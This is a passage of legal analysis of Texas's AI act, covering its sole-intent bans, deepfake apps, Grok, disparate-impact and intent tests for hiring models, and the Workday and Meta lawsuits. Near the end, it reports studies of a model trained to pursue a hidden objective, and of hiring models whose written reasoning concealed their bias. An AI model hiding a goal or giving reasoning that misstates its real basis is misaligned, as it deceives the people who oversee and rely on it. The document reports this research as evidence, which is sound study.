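Section 551.003, however, requires courts to construe the act broadly, to promote purposes that include protecting people from "known and reasonably foreseeable risks". In *Texas AI Law at 6 Months*, Driscoll (2026) writes that the two instructions "point in opposite directions" and that the first investigation of a biased model will force courts to reconcile them.

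The conflict is probably less serious than that. Judges normally apply a specific rule over a general one, and a broad reading of a statute cannot remove an element that the legislature wrote into it. A broad reading can still settle real doubts, such as whether a company that switches on a supplier's feature has "deployed" it.

The mention of foreseeable risks comes from HB 1709, where it accompanied a duty to guard against them. The presumption in section 552.105 that a defendant "used reasonable care as required under this chapter" is also left over from that bill, since none of the bans in chapter 552 requires reasonable care any longer. A developer could take great care while deliberately rigging a model against women, so evidence of care does not by itself disprove intent.

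### Whether a profit motive defeats "sole intent"

Section 552.057(1) bans developing or distributing an AI system with the sole intent of producing deepfakes that are illegal under the Penal Code. Suppose a developer charges $10 a month for an app that only turns photos of clothed people into fake nudes. The developer could argue that it wanted to earn money, so producing deepfakes was not its sole intent.

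In *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill*, the law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon reads the constitutional-rights ban in a way that would help developers. The firm writes that the harm "just can't be the only reason" why a company created the AI. If every reason counts, a profit motive always means that harm wasn't the sole intent, and hardly any business could violate either of the sole-intent bans.

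The text supports a narrower reading. Section 552.055 requires the sole intent "for the artificial intelligence system to" impair someone's rights, and section 552.057(1) requires the sole intent "of producing" the images. Both phrases describe what the developer wants the system to do. Earning money is the maker's reason for wanting the app to produce fake nudes, just as a contract killer's fee is his reason for wanting someone dead. The money does not give either of them a second, innocent intention.

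Shook, Hardy & Bacon's reading would also limit the ban on sexual images to little more than apps that people build for free, which cannot be what the legislature intended. The maker's best reply is that courts traditionally read laws that impose penalties narrowly, but the act's instruction to construe it broadly weakens that reply, and no court has decided the point.

The maker has a better defence if it can point to a different use. The Penal Code bans sexual deepfakes of people who have not consented, so the maker could say it built the app for adults who upload photos of themselves. Capriglione's March bill told courts to consider an app's marketing and terms of use in judging its "primary purpose or function". The legislature deleted that sentence, perhaps because "primary" and "sole" are different tests. A judge can still consider the adverts, and an advert suggesting that users undress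 a classmate would be strong evidence against this defence.

The same distinction applies to a model trained for both profit and censorship. Suppose a Texas city pays a developer to build a model that hides comments criticising the mayor on the city's official page. If the model does nothing else, the developer's only aim for it is to silence critics, and the fee is the reason for that aim. If the model also hides spam and threats, the developer wanted it to serve a lawful function too, so the sole-intent test is not met, however keen the developer was to silence the critics.

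A developer could exploit the sole-intent test by adding a token function, such as a photo sharpener in an undressing app. A court would have to decide whether the developer wanted the function or added it as cover.

A private company that trains its own chatbot to avoid some political opinion faces less legal risk. The First Amendment restricts the government, not private companies, and section 552.055 creates no new constitutional rights. The chatbot's users would normally have no constitutional right that the company could impair, so its intent would not matter.

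### Grok's image tools

In January 2026, California's attorney general began investigating xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, because people were using its chatbot Grok to make sexual deepfakes from ordinary photos, including photos of children. xAI restricted Grok's image tools on X to paying subscribers, then said it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothes.

When it introduced the subscriber limit, xAI already knew how some people were using the tools. An undressing app that kept charging with that knowledge would face a serious risk of liability under section 552.057(1), but xAI almost certainly would not. Grok also makes landscapes, logos and jokes, and nothing suggests that xAI built it only to produce illegal images. Knowing about a use does not amount to intending it, and even intending it alongside other uses would not meet the sole-intent test. The law firm Sidley Austin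 takes a similar view of general tools in Chambers' *Big Tech, Big Law* (2026), writing that the bans apply to "intentional-use cases and affirmative design choices".

HB 1709 would have produced the opposite result, because Grok was capable of making the images. Many other image generators can make them too, including ones whose makers try hard to prevent it, so a ban that broad would have punished careful and careless companies alike. The legislature could have chosen a rule in between, such as a ban on releasing an image tool without reasonable safeguards.

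The result could also depend on what counts as the "system", because a court can more easily find a single intent behind a smaller unit. The act defines an AI system as any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, which could describe a whole chatbot or one part of it. If a company fine-tuned a separate model to undress people in photos and offered it as one button in a large photo editor, the attorney general could argue that the model is itself a system with a single purpose. The company would argue that the system is the whole editor.

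Other Texas laws apply to some of the same conduct without the sole-intent test. According to Chambers, a 2025 law makes it a crime to knowingly produce or distribute intimate deepfakes without consent, and another requires social media platforms to remove explicit deepfakes within 48 hours of a report. Klibanoff (2026) reports in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* that Texas had still taken no action against Musk by late October, and that Musk was helping to fund the Senate campaign of Ken Paxton, the state's attorney general.

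### "Solely" in disability law

The federal wording closest to that of the Texas statute is in section 504 of the Rehabilitation Act of 1973, which bars federally funded programmes from excluding a qualified person "solely by reason of" a disability.

A 2012 decision by the federal appeals court that covers Tennessee is a good precedent against reading "sole" into the Texas ban on discrimination. A Tennessee nursing home had dismissed a nurse who had trouble walking, giving an angry outburst at work as the reason. She sued under the Americans with Disabilities Act, which does not contain the word "solely". The trial judge nevertheless told the jury that she could win only if her disability was the sole reason for her dismissal, and she lost. The appeals court ordered a new trial, holding that judges may not import the word from another disability law that does contain it.

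"Solely by reason of" concerns why someone treated a person badly, while "sole intent" concerns what a developer wanted a system to do. Suppose a federally funded college rejects a deaf applicant because an interpreter would cost $30,000 a year. The college can say that money was a reason, and the applicant can answer that the cost exists only because she is deaf. Money might count as a second reason for rejecting her, but it is much less likely to count as a second intent behind the undressing app, because the Texas wording is not about the maker's reasons.

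### *Cox v. Sony* and suppliers who know

The Supreme Court considered a supplier's intent in March 2026 in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*. Sony and other record companies had sued Cox, an internet provider, because it kept serving customers after repeated notices that those customers were sharing music illegally. A jury had awarded the record companies $1 billion.

The Supreme Court ruled for Cox. It held that a provider is liable for its customers' copyright infringement only if it intended them to use its service to infringe. The record companies could prove this intent by showing either that Cox had encouraged infringement or that it had tailored its service to infringement. Knowing that some customers would infringe was not enough.

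The ruling concerns copyright and does not bind judges reading a Texas statute, but its distinction also separates the two products. An undressing app resembles a service tailored to unlawful use, and a general image generator resembles an internet connection. The comparison is imperfect because Cox only carried files that its customers chose, while an image generator makes the illegal picture itself.

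Texas's sole-intent test is also harder to meet than the test in *Cox*. Suppose the maker of a general image generator advertises it as a way to make fake nude images of strangers. The maker has encouraged the unlawful use, which would satisfy the *Cox* standard if the use were copyright infringement. In Texas, the maker could still argue that this was not its sole intent because it also wanted people to make lawful pictures. The statute's discrimination ban requires "intent" without "sole", and that wording would have covered the maker.

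### Penalties, cure and defences

Only the attorney general can enforce chapter 552, so a rejected applicant cannot sue under it. Before suing, the attorney general must send the company written notice and wait 60 days. If the company fixes the violation in that time, documents the fix and changes its policies to prevent a repeat, the state cannot sue.

Otherwise the penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for each violation that a court considers curable and $80,000 to $200,000 for each one it considers uncurable. A continuing violation costs a further $2,000 to $40,000 a day. A court can also order the company to stop. If a court finds a violation and the attorney general recommends further action, a state agency that licenses the company can suspend its licence or add a penalty of up to $100,000.

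The total penalty depends heavily on how a court counts violations. Capriglione told IAPP that an insurer whose AI tool wrongly denied coverage to 5,000 homeowners could be liable for every denial. At the rates for uncurable violations, the penalties would total between $400 million and $1 billion. The example fits his own statute poorly, because the statute exempts most insurers from the discrimination ban and does not punish unintended errors. A defendant could also argue that it committed only one violation because it developed or deployed the system only once. Treating each rejection as a violation is easier to justify if each screening is a new deployment of the system.

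It is unclear how a developer would cure a bad intention, and the chapter does not define "curable" or "uncurable". A developer can delete a penalty for career gaps within 60 days, but it cannot restore the interviews that rejected applicants missed last year. The attorney general could call those rejections uncurable. The developer would answer that the notice requires it to cure the violation, not to compensate anyone.

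Chapter 552 also provides two defences. A defendant is not liable if someone else uses its system in a prohibited way, which gives the maker of a general image generator a second protection. It is also not liable if it discovers the violation through feedback, testing or state agency guidelines, or through an internal review while substantially following a recognised framework for managing AI risks. Under section 552.105, every defendant starts with a presumption of reasonable care, although Driscoll describes compliance with such a framework as the source of that presumption.

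The discovery defence fits oddly in a law about intent, since companies usually know what they intended without running tests. It makes sense if one engineer secretly rigs a model and the company's auditors catch him. The March bill protected a defendant that "discovers and cures" a violation, but the final version requires only discovery. Under a literal reading, a company could find the rigged feature, leave it in place and escape liability. A court could avoid that result by treating the decision to keep the feature as a new violation with its own intent.

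The attorney general has wide power to investigate and, after a single complaint through the official website, can demand a description of a system's purpose, training data, outputs, known limitations and safeguards. Ferraro and Saber conclude that the act will expose many companies to review but that few will be punished.

Rejected job applicants may have trouble starting this process, however. The website is for complaints by a "consumer", and the definition in the Texas Legislature's *Texas HB 149 Responsible Artificial Intelligence Act* excludes anyone acting in "a commercial or employment context". A company could argue that an applicant's complaint does not trigger the attorney general's power to demand documents. But the attorney general can also act on violations he discovers while investigating under other state laws, as Skadden's *Texas Charts New Path on AI With Landmark Regulation*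 (2025) notes.

### Enforcement by the end of 2026

Driscoll found in June 2026 that nobody had been sued or fined under the act in its first six months. Paxton sued several technology companies during that time, but under older laws. Crowell & Moring's *Texas Targets Big Tech With Wave of Suits and Investigations* (2026) describes suits in May against Netflix, Meta and WhatsApp under the Deceptive Trade Practices Act, the state's main consumer protection law.

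On October 23, 2026, Paxton sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. In a press release, his office accused ChatGPT of helping mass shooters and encouraging vulnerable people to kill themselves. Section 552.052 describes almost exactly these harms, but the suit's two claims are under the Deceptive Trade Practices Act and a law on children's online safety, according to Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (2026).

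The press release suggests why, since it alleges only that OpenAI pursued growth "despite knowing the dangers of ChatGPT". Under section 552.052 Paxton would have had to prove that OpenAI aimed to encourage suicide or violence, and he did not claim that. For the consumer-protection claim he can argue that OpenAI misled people about ChatGPT's safety. He is asking for up to $10,000 per violation (Smalley, 2026, *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety*), which is close to the penalty for a curable violation of chapter 552. With similar money available and less to prove, an attorney general has little reason to use the AI act unless he has direct evidence of a harmful aim.

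Nathan Johnson will succeed Paxton as attorney general, the first Democrat to win the office since 1994 (Klibanoff, 2026, *Democrat Nathan Johnson inherits GOP legal machine as Texas AG*). He and the state's new governor have promised more industry regulation and consumer protection, according to Law360's *Attys Consider Corporate Implications Of Blue Texas*. Johnson could bring the first case about a discriminatory model under section 552.056 without a change in the law. To reach a company like xAI under section 552.057(1), he would probably need the legislature to remove the word "sole", and perhaps to make knowledge sufficient for liability.

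## One hiring model under all three tests

The three tests can produce different results for the same decision. The example below uses one set of invented figures to show this, and they replace the figures used earlier for the hiring model.

A developer has finished two versions of the model. Model A uses career gaps and model B does not. An employer receives applications from 1,000 men and 1,000 women.

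| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Men advanced to interview | 300 | 290 |
| Women advanced to interview | 180 | 240 |
| Women's rate divided by men's | 0.60 | 0.83 |

The developer ships A and records three reasons in its file. A is 0.2 percentage points more accurate. It saves clients money because they interview 480 people instead of 530. The third reason, from a manager's note, is that clients prefer men. Assume that the developer is the employer's legal agent, so Title VII covers it.

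### Four versions of the facts

The file lists the reasons but not how much each one mattered. The table covers three possibilities and adds a fourth, in which nobody wrote the note but the developer had calculated the ratio of 0.60 before shipping A. It applies all three tests to sex, although no federal hiring law uses the sole-intent test.

| Facts | Sole intent | But-for | Motivating factor | Disparate impact | What the women can get |
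|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer would have shipped A without the note | Not met | Not met | Met | Arguable | A declaration, an order to change the practice, lawyers' fees |
| It would have shipped B without the note | Not met | Met | Met | Arguable | All Title VII remedies, including damages, for women B would have advanced |
| The note was the only reason | Met for the choice of A | Met | Met | Arguable | The same |
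| No note, but the developer knew the ratio | Not met | Not met | Not met | Arguable | Only what disparate impact brings: a court order and back pay, without compensatory or punitive damages |

Where the note counts, the developer cannot defend A as good for business, because *Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964*, as published by the EEOC, rules out that defence to a claim of intentional discrimination. The statute does allow an employer to hire by sex where sex is a genuine qualification "reasonably necessary" to the business, but a general preference among clients would hardly qualify.

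A woman who proves the note may still recover less than one who proves the disparity. If the same-decision defence succeeds, she can ask for back pay only if she also wins on disparate impact.

If the note was the only reason for choosing A over B, somebody must have added accuracy and cost to the file as cover, and the choice meets the sole-intent test. It would probably not meet the test as worded in Texas's sole-intent bans, because the developer also wanted A to find good candidates.

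Texas's discrimination ban requires only intent, so the attorney general could rely on the note in all three versions that include it. The developer might cure the violation by replacing A with B within 60 days. Otherwise, at the statutory rates, the penalty could be as low as $10,000 for one curable violation. It could reach $164 million if a court counted each of the 820 women's rejections as a separate uncurable violation.

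Without the note, the women can show what the developer knew, but under *Feeney* knowledge alone does not establish purpose. The developer's decision to pass over B is some evidence of purpose, but its strength depends on whether B was really as good.

### Whether B defeats the developer's justification

The disparity itself is easy to establish. Under the EEOC's guidelines, as Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, apply them, a gap calls for scrutiny if the ratio is below 0.8 and chance is an unlikely explanation. They test for chance by dividing the gap by its standard error, using the overall rate at which the model advances people. For model A that rate is 480 in 2,000, or 0.24:

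z = (0.30 − 0.18) / √(0.24 × 0.76 × (1/1000 + 1/1000)) ≈ 6.3

A z above 1.96 counts as statistically significant. Model B's ratio of 0.83 is above the 0.8 threshold, but its z is about 2.5, so chance does not easily explain its gap either. Watkins and Chen (2024), in *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, warn against treating the ratio as the legal test, as popular fairness software does. The EEOC is preparing to withdraw the guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*, but Title VII itself contains no ratio.

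It is harder to decide whether the developer should have adopted B. *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, a June 2026 opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, takes the view that an alternative must be equally effective and no more costly. B is slightly less accurate and leads to 50 more interviews, so the women lose on that view.

They can reply that the employer could save the same interviews by raising B's cutoff until it advanced only 480 people, and that A may not be more accurate. If the developer measured accuracy on 2,000 past applications, a difference of 0.2 percentage points is four applications. Two models with these results disagree about at least 70 people, 60 women and 10 men, and exactly one model is right about each. With 70 disagreements, A would have been right about 37 people and B about 33. Seventy coin tosses give a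 split at least that uneven 72% of the time.

The Office of Legal Counsel would still side with the developer, because it says a claimant cannot rely on a reasonably debatable difference in cost or effectiveness. Its opinion doesn't bind courts, and a judge could well find a four-application advantage too small to justify rejecting 60 more women. The women's safest course is to find a third model that is as accurate as A and has a gap as small as B's, which Black and colleagues would expect to exist.

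### Which women lost an interview

Model A rejected 820 women. Suppose that every woman it advanced would also have passed under B. B would have advanced 240 women in all, so the share of the rejected women who lost their chance through the choice of A is:

(240 − 180) / 820 = 60 / 820 ≈ 7.3%

Either model would have rejected the other 760. (The supposition can hold only for women. A advanced 300 men and B would have advanced 290, so at least ten men owe their interviews to A.)

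A woman chosen at random from the 820 therefore cannot show that she would probably have had an interview under B. This is true even without the supposition. If A and B had picked entirely different women, 240 of the 820 would have had interviews under B, which is still only 29%.

With a human decider, the inquiry often ends there. Suppose a recruiter had read all the applications himself and a statistician estimated that bias had kept 60 women from getting an interview. Nobody could identify the 60, because the recruiter cannot reread the applications without his bias and may not know why he rejected any particular woman. Unless one had other evidence, such as a remark about her, all 820 women would fail the but-for test, although the bias certainly harmed some of them.

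When there are two models, an expert can run the 820 applications through B and list the 60 it advances. In *Disparate (Algorithmic) Advantage*, the law professors Kim and Eisler (2026) argue that algorithms suit disparate-impact law better than people do, partly because an investigator can rerun them with altered inputs. Rerunning a model may matter even more for an individual's claim, because it can turn a 7% chance into near certainty.

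Bommasani and colleagues have already done this with real hiring models, using records of about 3.4 million applicants from pymetrics, a company whose models score people on how they play online games. They calculated how every applicant would have fared with every model. Each applicant would have passed at least one, though many had failed every model they actually faced. They also found 42 models that screened applicants for more than one company, so one design choice can keep the same person from getting several interviews.

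The rerun also helps the developer, because it shows that the 760 women whom B also rejects did not lose an interview. Before the rerun, each had a 7% chance of having lost one. If the developer would have shipped B without the note, the 60 women can seek damages, but the developer can use the rerun as a same-decision defence against everyone else.

Those 760 women may still be able to seek an injunction against A. *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), issued in the Workday case by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, explains that an applicant who wants a disparate-impact injunction need not show that she would have been hired. It is enough that a discriminatory system denied her the chance to compete on an equal footing and that she intends to apply through it again. Her qualifications may matter if she wants damages.

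Rerunning B proves that the choice of A led to the rejection of the 60, but not that the manager's view about clients led to the choice of A. Nobody can rerun his decision without that view. If the developer would have shipped A anyway, the 60 can prove that they lost their interviews because of A and still lose under the but-for test, because the note changed nothing.

If the employer hires one in ten of the people it interviews, the 60 women who were denied interviews lost about six jobs between them. The interviewers are human, so their decisions can't be rerun to show which six women would have been hired, and a court awarding back pay has to estimate.

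The method also requires the developer to have kept both models and the original applications. If the models are language models that answer a little differently each time, the expert has to run each application repeatedly. If B advances a woman in 80 of 100 runs, she can say that she would probably have had an interview, but she can't say so if it advances her in only 30.

### The same file with age instead of sex

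Now suppose the applicants are 1,000 people under 40 and 1,000 people aged 40 or over. Model A uses graduation year instead of career gaps, the older applicants get the same results as the women did, and the manager writes in the note that clients prefer younger staff.

The outcome changes most clearly when the developer would have shipped A anyway. In the sex discrimination case, the developer broke the law but owed no damages. Under the federal age discrimination law, it committed no violation, because *Gross* requires but-for cause.

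If the note was decisive or the only reason, the older applicants whom B would have advanced still win. However, the age law provides back pay, doubled for wilful violations, instead of Title VII's compensatory and punitive damages.

The two cases also differ in who has the burden of proof. Suppose a jury is convinced that the note played a part but cannot decide whether the developer would have shipped A or B without it. In the sex case, the developer has to prove that it would still have shipped A. It can't, so the 60 women can get damages. In the age case, the applicants get nothing because they have to prove that the developer would have shipped B.

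State law can reverse the result again. Texas applies the motivating-factor test to age. In *Wojcik v. Costco Wholesale Corporation*, a jury found that age was a motivating factor in Costco's decision to dismiss Lawrence Wojcik, but that Costco would have dismissed him anyway. The court awarded him lawyers' fees, costs and interest, and refused everything else he asked for.

If there is no note and the developer merely knew the ratio, whether an older applicant can bring a disparate-impact claim depends on where she lives. Judge Lin allows applicants to bring these claims, but HR Dive names two appeals courts that disagree, and the states they cover include Illinois and Florida.

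Even where the claim is available, B helps an older applicant less than it helps a woman. In *Smith v. City of Jackson* (2005), the Supreme Court held that an employer can defend itself under the age law by showing that it relied on a reasonable factor other than age, even if another method would have harmed older people less. However, the Office of Legal Counsel expressly left age out of its opinion, so its objections to disparate impact under Title VII do not extend to these claims.

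### If nobody noticed the career gaps

In another version of the sex example, nobody chose to use career gaps. The model processed whole CVs, and it learned to detect the gaps from employment dates during training. Nobody compared the results for men and women or built B.

The women's claim now fails all three intent tests at the first link. The manager's note may still be in the file, but it cannot have been a reason for a penalty he did not know about. The women would need to find another decision that the note influenced, such as his choice of training records, and show that this decision produced the penalty.

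An engineer can still establish the second link by retraining the model without the employment dates and seeing which women it advances. But without a motive behind the penalty, that link does not support a claim of intentional discrimination.

The disparate-impact claim is almost unaffected, because the ratio is 0.60 whether or not anyone calculated it. The women must identify a particular employment practice that caused the disparity. In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), women who challenged the discretion Wal-Mart gave thousands of local managers could not show that the managers had exercised it in a common way. Kim and Eisler argue that a hiring model avoids this problem because the model is the practice. Title VII also lets a claimant treat a whole decision process as one practice if she shows that its parts cannot be separated for analysis. The women could therefore bring their claim without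 knowing that career gaps were the cause.

They would lose one argument, at least for a time, because the developer cannot have refused to adopt B if B did not exist. Once the women's expert builds B and offers it, refusing it starts to count against the developer.

An older applicant in Illinois who was rejected before anyone noticed the pattern would have no claim at all under the federal age law.

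## How intent is proved

A manager's note that clients prefer men makes motive easy to prove, but few managers write such notes. Without one, a claimant has to ask the court to infer motive from what people at the developer did, what they knew and which options they rejected.

### The Arlington Heights factors

Judges often start with the kinds of evidence listed in *Village of Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.*, a 1977 Supreme Court case. Arlington Heights, a Chicago suburb with about 64,000 residents, 27 of them Black, had refused to rezone a plot for racially integrated housing. The Court told judges to consider a decision's effect, its background, the events leading up to it, any departures from normal procedure or the usual criteria, and what the decision-makers said at the time. The village won because it had zoned the area for single-family houses since 1959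 and had followed its normal procedure.

The case was about equal protection, but courts use the same clues under civil rights statutes. A developer's files can contain all of them.

| Clue | Where to look | What would suggest a purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Effect | Evaluation results by sex or race | A change widened the gap and nobody reversed it |
| Background | Data-selection notes, past complaints | The team chose hiring records it knew to be biased when it had better ones |
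| Events leading up | Dated changes to the objective specification | The team added a career-gap penalty a week after a client complained about too many women |
| Procedure | Release decisions | The manager skipped a bias review that every other model went through |
| Usual criteria | Known alternatives that the team rejected | The team ships its most accurate model every time except this one |
| Statements | Labelling guides, messages, minutes | The guide tells labellers to mark down "family commitments" |

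Most of these clues could have an innocent explanation. The manager may have skipped the review because the launch was late. Several together are harder to explain away, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose that one in 20 developers whose models have a large gap wanted it, so the odds are 1 to 19. Suppose too that a developer who wanted the gap is six times as likely as the others to skip the review, and four times as likely to pass over an equally accurate model with a smaller gap. If the developer did both, the odds become:

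1/19 × 6 × 4 = 24/19, a probability of 24/43 ≈ 56%

The skipped review alone would raise the probability to only 24%, well short of "more likely than not". No court calculates like this, and multiplying overstates the probability if both clues have the same cause, such as a rushed launch. Still, a claimant who obtains only one of the two documents will probably lose.

In February 2026 a federal appeals court applied the *Arlington Heights* approach to a proxy for race. Philadelphia had changed its admissions policy for four selective high schools to favour qualified students from certain zip codes and fill the remaining places by lottery. A trial judge had rejected three parents' challenge, but the appeals court found enough evidence for a reasonable factfinder to conclude that the policy had a discriminatory purpose and effect, according to the law firm Rieders Travis. The factors that mattered,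 according to JD Supra's *Third Circuit Finds Zip Codes May Be Impermissible Proxy for Race*, were the racial make-up of the favoured zip codes, how decisive the preference was, and its connection to the stated goals for racial proportions. A court assessing a career-gap penalty could similarly ask how many of the people with gaps are women, whether the penalty rejects them outright or deducts a point, and whether anyone had linked it to the number of women hired.

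The Supreme Court may soon change what such claimants have to prove about effects. On October 19, 2026, it agreed to decide whether people challenging a neutral admissions policy must show that their group did worse than its share of the applicant pool. The Association for Education Fairness' *Petition for writ of certiorari* (2026), which brought the case to the Court, argues that the appeals courts disagree on this question. Suppose a public university's hiring model would advance 35% of women and 30% of men, and a manager who thinks this is too many women adds a penalty that lowers their rate to 30%. He meant to harm women, but they could not show that they did worse than their share, because they still advance in proportion to it.

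### Statistics and foreseeable effects

A large enough disparity is strong evidence that someone intended it. In *Teamsters v. United States* (1977), only eight of a trucking company's 1,828 long-distance drivers were Black. The government also presented testimony about more than 40 specific incidents, and the Supreme Court found that it had proved intentional discrimination.

Ten years later, in *McCleskey v. Kemp*, the Court was much less willing to rely on numbers. A study of more than 2,000 murder cases in Georgia had found that defendants charged with killing white people were 4.3 times as likely to get a death sentence as those charged with killing Black people. The Court refused to infer that Warren McCleskey's jury had discriminated, partly because a different jury decides each case. That objection doesn't apply to a hiring model, since one model makes all the recommendations. But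 statistics about those recommendations describe the model's behavior, and old data can produce a gap between groups that no one intended.

Evidence of foreseeable effects has the same limit. *Feeney* let courts infer purpose from an inevitable harm, but the inference weakens when a legitimate aim explains the decision just as well. Accuracy explains why a developer ships its most accurate model, but not why it passed over an equally accurate model with a smaller gap. The list of alternatives the developer rejected is therefore one of the most useful documents a claimant can get.

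### The McDonnell Douglas steps and their critics

Individual claimants without direct evidence usually rely on the three steps of *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973). The claimant makes an initial case, the employer gives a lawful reason, and the claimant then shows that the reason is a pretext.

The Fifth Circuit's *Holloway v. Procter & Gamble Manufacturing Company* (2026) shows how claimants fail at the third step. The company said it had fired Brandon Holloway for breaking its purchasing rules and misusing a company credit card. He said it had treated colleagues of another race better, but admitted in sworn testimony that everything he had was "based off of how I feel" and how other people felt. He had gathered no evidence about those colleagues, and he lost. An applicant whom a model rejects will usually know even less about how it treated other applicants.

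Two of the three judges added that the framework itself is wrong, adopting criticisms by Justice Clarence Thomas. At summary judgment, a judge ends a case before trial because there is no real factual dispute for a jury. They argued that a claimant should only have to show that such a dispute exists, but that the framework makes her prove her initial case as more likely than not. They also objected to the pretext step, because under Title VII a claimant can win even if the employer's stated reason was one of its real reasons.

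The second criticism matters especially for AI, because a developer's stated reason will often be true. A penalty for career gaps may have improved a model's accuracy, and a manager may also have liked it because it kept mothers out. A claimant who must show that accuracy was a pretext could lose a case she could win under the motivating-factor test. Many courts already let claimants argue mixed motives instead, so abandoning the framework would help most where judges apply it strictly.

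The Supreme Court has not taken that step. In March 2025 it declined to hear a case about the framework, *Hittle v. City of Stockton*, and Justices Thomas and Gorsuch dissented. Three months later, in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services*, a case brought by a heterosexual woman who had lost out to gay colleagues, the Court unanimously rejected an extra hurdle that some courts had set for members of majority groups. It only assumed "without deciding" that the framework applies at summary judgment, according to Constangy's *Justice Thomas continues to ask litigants to challenge McDonnell Douglas standard*. The Court turned away another challenge in January 2026, according to Employment Law Worldview's *Rethinking Summary Judgment in Employment Discrimination Litigation* (2026), and one more that autumn, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Take Up Fired Black Counselor's Bias Suit*.

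### Do algorithms make discrimination easier to prove?

Two works from 2018 give opposite answers. In *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms*, Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein argue that algorithms can make discrimination easier to detect. A human recruiter may hide his reasons or not know them. The people who build an algorithm have to decide what it should predict, which inputs it may use and which data it learns from, and a court can examine those decisions. An investigator can also change an input and see whether the output changes, without understanding the model's inner workings. Kleinberg and colleagues add that this works only if the law makes developers keep the data and records and let investigators see them.

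Yavar Bathaee reaches a much gloomier conclusion in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation*. Tests of intent require a person who wanted the outcome, or at least foresaw it. The designer may have done neither if the model works out for itself how to meet its objective. For instance, a trading program whose only objective is to make money might learn to manipulate the market. Tests of causation also fail if nobody can tell what the model relied on. Bathaee distinguishes "weak" black boxes, whose inputs a tester can roughly rank by importance, from "strong" ones, whose inputs can't be ranked even roughly.

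Research since then has weakened Bathaee's argument about causation. In 2025 Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks ran hiring tests in which language models favoured Black and female candidates by up to 12 percentage points. When they removed the internal patterns that tracked race and sex from several open models, the gap stayed below 2.5 points, which is evidence that those patterns caused most of it. The models' written reasoning gave no sign of the bias, so a court should not rely on a model's own explanation.

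Such methods depend on how much access investigators have. In another 2025 experiment, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and challenged four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded. The fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed. This result supports both Kleinberg and colleagues' conclusion and the condition they attach to it.

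Neither experiment bears on Bathaee's point about intent. To find out why a manager chose a model, claimants need the records of human choices that Kleinberg and colleagues emphasise. Hilbert regards the difficulty as a problem with evidence rather than with legal concepts, because companies hold information that claimants lack.

Courts can order companies to disclose large amounts of evidence. In a copyright case, a judge made OpenAI hand over 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations. Claimants in employment cases have had less success getting evidence.

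### Workday's bias tests

In 2025 the applicants suing Workday asked for the group-membership data it had used to check its models for bias. Workday said "no such data exists", and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California accepted this. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler, who handles evidence disputes in the case, asked for further arguments about Workday's internal data and audit documents. The applicants never filed theirs, according to a later order published by Justia.

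They tried again in April 2026, and Judge Beeler ruled in late May. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, describes the outcome.

| What the applicants sought | Ruling | What they can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Workday's bias-testing data | Refused as privileged | Run their own tests, if they can get data |
| Applicant data belonging to Workday's customers | Refused, because Workday has no right to it on demand | Subpoena the customers |
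| Workday's workforce reports and federal contractor compliance documents | Granted | Use them as evidence of what Workday knew |
| Applicants' names and other identifying details | Moot | Use data without names, which they had said was enough |

The privilege for legal advice normally protects what a client and lawyer tell each other, not the underlying facts. The applicants argued that test code is engineers' work and does not become secret just because a lawyer is involved. But Workday's lawyers had selected the test data themselves, and Judge Beeler held that disclosing it could reveal their thinking. Workday had also shown that it ran the tests to get legal advice and had not submitted them to a regulator.

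She found that the tests had "probative value" for the disparate-impact claims, even if they were "not the best evidence", Favro reports in *AI Governance*. Judge Lin left the ruling in place on June 24, according to *The Black Box Stays Partially Closed*, a newsletter from Houston Harbaugh, a law firm that defends employers.

The loss could hurt an intent claim more than a disparate-impact claim. With enough data, the applicants can measure the tools' effects themselves, but a new test cannot show what Workday knew in 2023 or what it did with that knowledge. The workforce reports only partly fill this gap, because although Workday screens its own applicants with the same tools, the reports describe one employer's staff.

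Judge Beeler rejected the applicants' argument that Workday gave up the privilege by advertising its bias testing in a fact sheet. But Houston Harbaugh warns that a company risks losing the privilege if it tells the court that its tests found no bias. Routine tests for business or regulatory purposes would also be hard to protect. Favro contrasts the ruling with two others in which judges rejected privilege claims because lawyers had played little or no part in creating the material. In one, a criminal defendant could not keep secret 31 documents he had generated with the chatbot Claude, so a manager who asks a chatbot how to shortlist fewer women may also be creating evidence.

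### The layoffs at Meta

On July 13, 2026, 26 Meta employees sued the company over its plan to cut about 8,000 jobs. They alleged that Meta had chosen whom to dismiss with the help of AI tools, including an internal chatbot, software that scored productivity from keystrokes and mouse activity, and dashboards showing how much each person used AI. The employees said Meta made no allowance for people on medical or parental leave, who cannot earn such scores (Ortutay and Olson, 2026, *26 Meta employees sue, alleging AI-driven layoff picks hit workers*).

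Meta denied that AI had selected anyone for layoffs. A human resources director declared that managers had used neutral criteria such as job level, tenure, skills and past performance ratings (Sellers, 2026, *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims*).

On July 17 Judge William Orrick refused to halt the dismissals. He found "serious questions" about the merits but not a likelihood that the employees would win, because the two sides' sworn accounts conflicted and nobody had yet tested Meta's. He wrote that the employees "were not in the rooms where it happened". He also held that back pay or damages could later make up for most of the harm. Manatt's *Employees Sue Meta Over Alleged AI-Selected Termination* reports that he was more concerned about four employees who might have to leave the country if they lost their Meta-sponsored visas, and that he ordered Meta to explain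 why it had selected them.

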